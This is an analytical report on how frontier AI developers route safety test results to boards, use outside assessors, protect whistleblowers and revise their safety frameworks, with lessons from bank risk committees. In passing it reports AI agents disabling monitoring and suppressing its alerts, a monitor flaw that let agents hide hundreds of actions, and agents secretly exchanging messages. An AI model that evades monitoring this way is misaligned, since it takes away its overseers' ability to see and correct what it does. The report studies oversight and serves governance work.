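The team that ran the test handles the result first. Under OpenAI's framework, the routine tests before a launch measure only proxies for a dangerous capability, so a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as trials by human experts, before making a "holistic judgment". This is sensible because tests contain errors, but it also gives the team a defensible reason to spend ten days rerunning the test or to decide that the first score was a mistake. A low score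 is less likely to get the same scrutiny because it does not delay a launch. OpenAI has sometimes guarded against this by treating a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

The result then goes to the managers on the Safety Advisory Group. By this stage, even if nobody has lied, a 60-page report may have become a few slides, and "two of five experts thought the model gave decisive help" may have become "expert opinion was mixed". The group can ask for more evidence, which takes time, or advise that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make the decision.

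Company leaders also report safety findings to the board. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the advisory group was instead to review all the reports and send them to both the leadership and the board, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that company leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on evaluations for "major model releases". The executives who want to launch can therefore choose what the briefing contains, and perhaps which releases count as major. The committee was also to have regular contact with the safety and security teams, so a member could question the evaluator directly, but would first need some hint that there was something to ask about.

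The directors themselves can fail to pursue the finding. A part-time committee may accept a reassuring summary or put off a difficult question until its next meeting, when the model is already on sale.

A finding unrelated to a launch has a less certain route to the board. Under the framework, staff who detect a possible safety incident judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", with no mention of directors. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a suspicious cyber test continue was the sort that can stay at this level. The framework also gives oversight "for EU purposes" to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, so some findings may have to reach a third board.

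Some findings may never reach a person. According to the Associated Press, California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

### The management bodies in between

Each of the three best-known developers has its own body or officer between the testers and the board.

| Body | What it decides | Who hears from it |
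|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI's leaders, who decide and then brief the SSC |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides, with the chief executive, whether a model's risks are acceptable | The board and the trust, normally after the decision |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Review and approve the plan for responding to a warning result | Google's management; the framework of February 2025 names no committee of Alphabet's board |

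OpenAI gave its advisory group a larger role in 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had put "all governance" of safety under the group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, and its leadership was to rotate every year. Rotation brings in fresh opinions, but a chair who opposes a launch may soon return to a job that depends on the people she opposed.

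The group's formal duties also differ between OpenAI's two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newer Frontier Governance Framework omits this duty, as Not For Private Gain points out. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, so the more precise commitment in the older one has less legal force.

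Anthropic relies on one officer to bring safety findings to the board. This makes a finding less likely to get lost between committees, and makes it clear who is responsible if one does. But the officer both assesses the risk and helps decide whether to take it. A high test score is not a breach of the company's policy, so the rule on promptly telling the board about serious breaches would not apply. Directors might first read about the score in the next Risk Report.

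The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets early-warning thresholds below the level at which a capability becomes critical. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan. One or more of three management bodies then review the plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Alphabet's risk committee deals with AI "as needed", so a manager would presumably have to decide that the directors needed to know.

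### Three lines and an internal auditor

Banks and many other companies use the three lines model to organise risk management. The people who take a risk manage it from day to day. Risk specialists monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. The EU code describes much the same division of responsibility for AI developers.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). He argued that it would help companies find risks that nobody was managing and help boards supervise executives. His *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) focuses on the auditors. Unlike a safety team, an internal audit function is independent of senior management and normally reports to the board's audit committee. Schuett thought it could identify ineffective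 safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers.

An auditor in the biological example could ask for every result above a threshold in the past six months and trace each one up towards the board. If there were nine and staff had explained away four, she would want to know who did so, on what evidence, and whether the advisory group heard about it. She could also compare the evaluator's report with the slides the directors saw.

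One objection is that auditors do not know enough about AI. Someone trained to check accounts cannot tell whether a biological test was hard enough, and might approve a worthless test because its paperwork is in order. Schuett accepts that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether the people involved can recognise bad practices. He also warns that internal audit slows a company down and that senior managers can capture it.

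A developer can answer part of the objection by hiring machine learning specialists as auditors or paying outside experts to help the auditors. Auditors also need no technical knowledge to detect many failures, such as a missing test, a late report or a warning that nobody passed on. These replies are good when the problem is a lost finding but weaker when the test itself is poor, especially if the company borrows its technical auditors from the research team and sends them back a year later. To catch poor tests, directors probably need outsiders who test models for a living.

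### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic announced a similar plan, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. An employee can hear over lunch that a test went badly and then read what colleagues wrote about it. An outsider with the same access could find results that managers had played down.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examining its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted them on site. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive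 details from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A director with the full report could have demanded proof of the fixes, but it is not known whether any director received the report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give some of the assessors more freedom to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training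 run it has agreed to assess. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Access to employees is the weakest part. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the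 relationships.

An assessor could take secrets to a rival, which justifies strict rules about what information leaves the company. It is a weaker reason to restrict who may talk to an assessor inside the company. If the evaluator in the example were not on the list, her managers could find out that she wanted to talk to Apollo before she had done so.

None of the terms that Mowshowitz quotes provides for sending the assessors' findings to the SSC. Some of the work is for publication, while the "primary audience" for Goodfire's is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is perhaps what directors most need to know. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should come closer to such a check, because it will include information on how test results affect release decisions. The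 SSC could ask for full copies of all the reports now. It could also offer to settle disputes over access or redaction, since managers have an interest in the outcome.

### Reporting past a manager

SB 53 requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers. The company must update her every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

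This route is valuable because the law does not let managers decide which reports are important enough to pass on. But a quarterly deadline is too slow for a launch in three weeks. The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator would qualify, while an engineer on a product team who noticed the same problem might not.

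At OpenAI, it is unclear which directors must receive the reports. The law refers to directors of the developer, and OpenAI names an operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for compliance, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation. Most of the committee's known members also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, is entitled to the safety information those directors receive. The reports would probably reach the committee this way, but sending them there directly would be simpler.

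Employees who distrust every internal route can report to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause for concern. In the EU, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that allows anonymous communication and sets deadlines for replies. An official who received such a report could ask the company's directors what they knew.

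### The letter from three dismissed employees

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. A week later they published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they explained that they were writing to these bodies because the bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They worried that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

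Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

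Wang's case was different. By the letter's account, she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). After the letter appeared, OpenAI's research leaders published a longer reply, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone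 for doing so. They declined to argue the details in public.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The employees gave specific accounts, but they have an interest in clearing their names. OpenAI gave almost no specifics. Employers often have good reasons to keep such matters private, but this leaves outsiders unable to check OpenAI's version. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were troublesome. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, which would make it harder to say what the rule was.

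The SSC could find out by having an outside lawyer read the investigation file, interview the three and compare their treatment with that of other staff who made similar mistakes. The letter mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo", an allegation its authors say OpenAI never put to them. The SSC depends on staff for warnings, so it should want to know whether anyone got into trouble over a document meant for directors.

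The committee has not replied publicly. The published answer came from research leaders, who are part of the management that the three were trying to bypass. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, but colleagues wondering whether it is safe to write to directors can see only that three people did so after losing their jobs and that managers answered.

SB 53 might not have helped them much. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It might protect Korbak's warnings to his managers, but probably not his conversations with METR, which is none of these.

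In their letter, the fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside assessors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders claimed to agree strongly with it. The fear that the dismissals would end work with outside assessors has not come true, since OpenAI signed with METR in November. But all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

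### What a useful board report would contain

A good report to directors makes it hard for anyone along the way to lose a finding. It should include:

- every result above a threshold since the last report, including those that staff later put down to error, with the reasons;
- the evaluator's conclusion in her own words, and any disagreement within the management safety body;
- the tests that staff planned but did not run, or ran on an older version of the model;
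- each safety incident, with the date staff first noticed it and the date they first told a director;
- how much of the company's internal testing its monitors covered, since OpenAI's did not run on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack;
- the decision that management wants, the deadline, and what would change its mind.

OpenAI should already have material for the last item. Its Frontier Governance Framework requires staff to document why they consider a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

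For the biological example, the first page might show that the model scored 62 against a threshold of 50, that it scored 48 on a second run, and that two of five experts thought it gave decisive help. The evaluator wants four more weeks, while the head of product wants to launch on time with extra filters. A director who knows no biology can still ask why the second run should count for more than the first, or how well the filters would work against a patient expert. The full test reports should be attached for a technical adviser to read.

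Company lawyers may prefer a vaguer report or a spoken briefing, because a clear written warning is a red flag that stockholders can later use against directors who ignored it. The committee can still insist on a clear written report. It should receive the report at the same time as the chief executive, who can add comments but not change the text.

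## Who approves a change to a safety framework, and who answers for it?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides on changes to the company's main safety framework, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. California and the EU require companies to record and explain their changes but not to get approval from anyone outside the company, so the people a safety rule restrains can usually loosen it themselves.

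A threshold does not restrict a company while all its models score far below it. When a model gets close, managers find out how much delay the rule will cause and how many customers they will lose. They also learn more about whether the rule is any good, because their staff have just spent weeks testing at that level. The company therefore has its best evidence for changing a threshold when it also has the strongest commercial motive to loosen it, and a director cannot tell from the timing alone which of them prompted a request.

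On 14 May 2025, Anthropic put a small revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, into effect. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Under the revision, those safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. The old rule may have been unrealistic, since few companies can defend themselves against their most trusted engineers. But Anthropic could have worked that out earlier, instead of changing the rule just before it first applied.

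### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April, the day before the company released its o3 model. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

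OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework loosened some rules and tightened others. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked danger and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It also set out safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), including when staff use the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and gave staff clearer guidance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, praised the clearer structure and the attention to internal use, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

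The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

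The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. The clause might let OpenAI drop to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's 4 as a reason to drop to 2, because it would have to stay above 4. OpenAI's safeguards would settle just above the rival's level, at least until a third company released a dangerous model with safeguards at 1. The condition about overall risk offers weaker protection, because the more help with dangerous tasks people can already get elsewhere, the easier it is to argue that one more model adds little risk.

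OpenAI's managers make these judgments and also decide on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it. The board's power is of little use, however, if directors hear about a change after the launch it made possible.

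In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the SSC would approve a new safety framework. The version published seven months later does not record whether the committee approved it. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general may since have given the committee a right to approve changes, because amending a safety rule is an action on safety and security. Only the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company could confirm that.

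### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Its existing Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore has two sets of rules for many of the same dangers, with different procedures for changing them.

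The safety group, executive leaders and five named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose updates to the newer framework. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". That could mean a vote before the change takes effect or a presentation afterwards, and OpenAI does not say who gives final approval.

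It makes sense for lawyers to run the process, because the document is meant to satisfy laws. But they will mainly check whether the wording complies, so the safety committee needs to see a draft early enough to ask whether the rule would prevent harm.

Not For Private Gain, the campaign that assessed OpenAI's promises in September 2026, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The newer framework leaves out the instruction to stop developing a model at the Critical level, makes outside testing more clearly optional, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has already released to customers. These weaknesses are serious because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework.

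In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI had dropped 13 months earlier. The EU code requires signatories to address manipulation, so OpenAI had to include it and cannot remove it on its own authority, as it could with persuasion. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory and relies heavily on monitoring after release.

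### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI had not written safeguards for models at Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Until it specified some, it was to "halt further development" of any model that reached that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the safety framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI's 18 August announcement gave no date for the new version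 and did not name a body that would approve it.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, 16 days after the promise. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework. Its practice has changed, however. In November, the company said that a model must now pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and then to customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether these reviews will become part of the framework or who would have to agree to relax them.

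Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how strictly one reads the rule. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped developing Astra until the framework contained a Critical standard. Instead, it paused many training and testing jobs and let others continue once they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI could answer that the framework does not require it to specify the safeguards in any particular place, and that its 1 September announcement had a section on them. It could add that the duty to halt began only when it formally designated the model as Critical.

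Both answers are defensible, but together they make the rule very weak. The company could choose when the duty began and meet it the same day by publishing a web page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company released Astra with significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. But nobody could compare those protections with a standard OpenAI had set before it knew what Astra could do.

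Some of OpenAI's new rules are in blog posts. Since August, for example, staff who receive the most serious kind of monitoring alert have had 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sensible, but no published procedure would apply if managers wanted to extend the 30 minutes to two hours, and directors might never hear of the change.

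### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do alone, and an appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause. In exchange, it promises regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

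Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Under the policy, the trust could advise on the rewrite but not refuse it. For a change this large, Anthropic could publish the trust's advice alongside the new text, so outsiders would know whether the trustees had objected.

GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow. It also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The honesty argument is reasonable, since a false promise may mislead governments into thinking a danger is under control. But Anthropic's earlier pledge had no condition about competitors. If the company had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023, before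 employees and customers had relied on the stronger version.

Anthropic's first four versions appeared over 20 months, while the next five, starting with the February rewrite, took effect in under five months. The later versions are dated April, May and July, and include one of 29 April listed by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. Frequent revision can be a sign of care, but it makes an important change easier to miss, especially for a part-time trustee. It helps that Anthropic published a copy of the May version with the changes marked.

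Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or significantly changed, so readers can compare the results with what was first written. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of defeating the company's own safeguards that worked at least as well as its hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic reported that it met this goal in October, before the January 2027 deadline. A goal that Anthropic missed and then weakened would be a better test of this record, because a company has little reason to hide a success.

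Anthropic has continued to delay work voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 30 November) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei recommended in the blog post describing these delays. Unless the company writes the wait into its policy, management could presumably shorten it without a board vote.

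### Google, Meta and the habit of copying

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its safety framework mostly added rules, including a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The revision came about eight weeks before the company released Gemini 3 Pro. Alphabet's risk committee has no power to approve such a revision, so management can adopt one unless the full board steps in.

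Meta published its first framework in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI drew partly on it to choose its criteria for which dangers to track, and noted that two of its own new internal reports paralleled Anthropic's. This borrowing spreads good ideas quickly, but weaker rules can spread the same way, which makes GovAI's worry more plausible.

None of the revisions or plans in this table needed the consent of anyone outside the company, as far as the published rules show.

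| Revision | Main change | Who decides under the company's rules | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The chief executive or his delegate | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board may reverse |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause whatever competitors do | The board | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the trust gives its view |
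| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Adds a separate set of rules for regulators | Not specified; the legal department runs the process for updates | The SSC and the Irish board see material updates |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, update promised in August 2026 | Is meant to cover safeguards across training and release | The chief executive or his delegate, unless the contract gives the SSC a say | As in April 2025 |

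### What the law requires of a change

Signatories to the EU code must explain in their framework how they will update it. Each update must carry a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the company changed its rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

A signatory must also assess its framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff are not following it. A serious incident or near miss involving "similar models" can be such a reason, so the Hugging Face attack probably obliged OpenAI, and perhaps some competitors, to reassess their frameworks. The assessment covers the next 12 months as well as the present. It must also list each failure to follow the framework, with the reasons, and a board committee should want to read that list before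 it approves a change.

The code also requires the framework to include, for each of the main systemic risks, at least one tier that the model has not reached. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the highest cyber tier has almost exactly the same wording as the Critical level that Astra reached. The published version has only three tiers, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth, though the fuller copy it gives the Commission's AI Office may contain one.

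The code's deadline for confirming a framework, two weeks before a model goes on the market, does not clearly apply to later updates, so a company might argue that it can revise a threshold in the week of a launch. The AI Office could reply that signatories must interpret the code in light of its purpose and keep their frameworks at least state of the art. A revision made only to meet a launch date would be hard to defend on either ground. But the office might not receive the revised framework until five business days after the company confirmed it, when the model could already be on sale.

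California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that loosened a rule two weeks before a launch could therefore wait until 16 days after the launch to publish its reasons. The law sets no standard for the justification.

A company must follow its old framework until it adopts an amendment, so it cannot ignore a rule and later claim to have already changed it. The attorney general could ask exactly when the company adopted the change and who agreed to it, and dated committee minutes would be the natural evidence.

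### Why not forbid changes?

A company needs to revise its safety framework over time. Tests that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones become too easy, and new dangers appear, such as agents that secretly exchange messages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the first version as a "living document", and Anthropic (2026) argues that rules for managing risk should be "iterative".

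Leaving a safety framework unchanged can also do harm. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then 17 months old, still did not reflect the company's division into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. Staff checking which board could overrule a release would have found an out-of-date answer.

The argument against easy changes is that they defeat the purpose of deciding in advance how much risk to accept. If managers can change the rule whenever they have a plausible reason, the company is back to judging each case under pressure. Managers of a large AI company can nearly always find one, and may sincerely believe it.

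A board can reduce this conflict by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. Managers should be able to tighten a rule overnight, but to loosen one they should need the committee's consent and should publish their reasons before the change takes effect. The looser rule should not apply to a model whose test results they have already seen. The drawback is that a badly chosen threshold will occasionally delay a harmless model by some weeks. This hurts the company and its customers, but a dangerous model released under a badly chosen looser threshold could do far more harm, mostly to people who had no say in the decision.

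In some emergencies, even a short delay will be dangerous. For instance, hospitals under attack from a rival's model might need a new defensive tool immediately. A committee could grant an exception for that tool and those hospitals. This is safer than revising the framework because the old rule still applies to the next model, so managers have to argue their case again.

### A request three weeks before a launch

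Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate at planning a dangerous biological procedure by at least 20 percentage points. The company tests its new model with 100 volunteers. Of the 50 who have only the internet, 5 (10%) succeed, compared with 17 (34%) of the 50 who also have the model. The increase is 24 points, so the safeguards apply. They would take two months to build, but the launch is in three weeks. Management asks the board's safety committee to raise the threshold to 30 points.

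Managers argue that the new model would add little to the danger, because a rival's model that has been on sale for a month produced a 22-point increase in a similar test. They also say that some biologists think the test is easier than real laboratory work.

The committee should ask:

- When did anyone first suggest a higher threshold, and had they seen this model's score?
- What has the company learned about the danger itself, apart from the cost of the safeguards?
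- What do the evaluator and the safety managers recommend, and does anyone disagree?
- Which safeguards would the model do without, and what would replace them?
- If the next model scores 33, will management ask for 40?
- Could the launch go ahead under the present rule, perhaps with a small group of vetted customers?

The first question may be the most useful, and it requires no knowledge of biology. A memo criticising the threshold eight months before the test would be good evidence that staff had a real objection to it, but the committee should be much more sceptical if the first criticism came the day after the test.

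A technical adviser should also examine the numbers. With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true increase could plausibly range from 8 to 40 points. Based on this test alone, there is a little over a one in five chance that the model exceeds even the proposed threshold of 30, so the result is too uncertain to show that the model is safe under the new rule. Four times as many volunteers would halve the margin of error, but the company could hardly recruit and test them all in three weeks.

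The argument about the rival is incomplete. The company has tested what the rival's model can do, but customers may not get the same help from it if the rival's filters work well. Even OpenAI's clause on competitors would not allow the change as management has framed it, because the clause covers the level of safeguards, not the capability threshold. To use the clause, managers would have to show that the rival had no comparable safeguards and keep their own stronger than the rival's.

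The complaint about the test is stronger, but it justifies a harder test rather than a higher threshold. If the biologists are right, volunteers using the model will struggle with more realistic tasks, and the increase may fall below 20 points. If they are wrong, the company will find out before the release. The committee should probably refuse the change for this model, pay for the harder test and agree to consider a different threshold for later models.

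### Who could challenge the committee's answer?

At OpenAI, managers could formally adopt the change to the Preparedness Framework before the SSC had considered it. The committee could review their decision, and the board could reverse it. The committee's powers go beyond the company's thresholds, so it could also leave the new threshold in place and still require the old safeguards for this model. The framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. Employees could therefore find out if managers had overruled the group.

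If the SSC approved the change, outsiders would have few ways to challenge it. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but a new threshold does not change that authority. If OpenAI also amended its Frontier Governance Framework, the attorney general could check whether it published a justification on time and followed the old rule until then. He could not reject the change just because he found the reasons weak.

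Anthropic's board would have to consult the trustees before raising a threshold. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trustees have included Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist, since October 2026. He should be able to interpret a margin of error. If the board ignored the trustees' advice, they could replace the directors they had elected, though probably after the launch. An outside reviewer could also criticise the decision when examining the next Risk Report.

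At Alphabet, the risk committee could only ask the full board to refuse a change to the safety framework. Meta's board could also refuse a change, but its directors would need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to be re-elected.

Stockholders at any of these companies would probably have a weak case if the directors had made an informed decision, and a better one if the board had no system for finding out that managers had changed the threshold. After an informed decision, directors would answer mainly to whoever can remove them. At OpenAI, that is chiefly the Foundation's board, which has nearly the same members as the company's own board.

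## What does experience in other industries show about board risk committees?

Having a board risk committee seems to do little good by itself. Large American banks must have one, and a careful test of that requirement found no evidence that it changed how much risk they took. Banks with powerful risk officers and experienced, active committees fared better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, though this may be because cautious banks chose to have both. Silicon Valley Bank, Boeing and BP each had a board committee responsible for the kind of risk that later led to serious failures.

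### The rules for banks

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to companies that own banks and have at least $100 billion in assets. Each must have an independent board committee whose only job is to oversee risk management. These companies therefore cannot assign that oversight to their audit committees, as the EU code would let an AI developer do. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including records of its decisions.

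The chair must not have worked for the company in the past three years, or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive in that time. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. This is a modest standard, since the other members need no such experience.

The rules also require a chief risk officer, who oversees the setting of risk limits and checks that the bank stays within them. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive cannot easily keep a warning from the directors. The committee must receive the officer's reports at least every quarter. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the bank's risks, which would rule out, for example, a large bonus tied to the bank's growth.

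A bank's risk committee also approves the company's risk-management policies. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the safety framework, which OpenAI's chief executive can change, though the board can reverse those changes. However, the Federal Reserve's rules do not give the bank's committee a veto over any particular loan or trade. A bank's committee therefore has more power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to set the rules, as far as the published documents show, but less power to stop a particular decision.

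### Do the committees reduce risk?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average risk committee.

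The main measure of risk was how far a bank's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days. The average fall was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, its fall the next year was 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method, which would reduce the average to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

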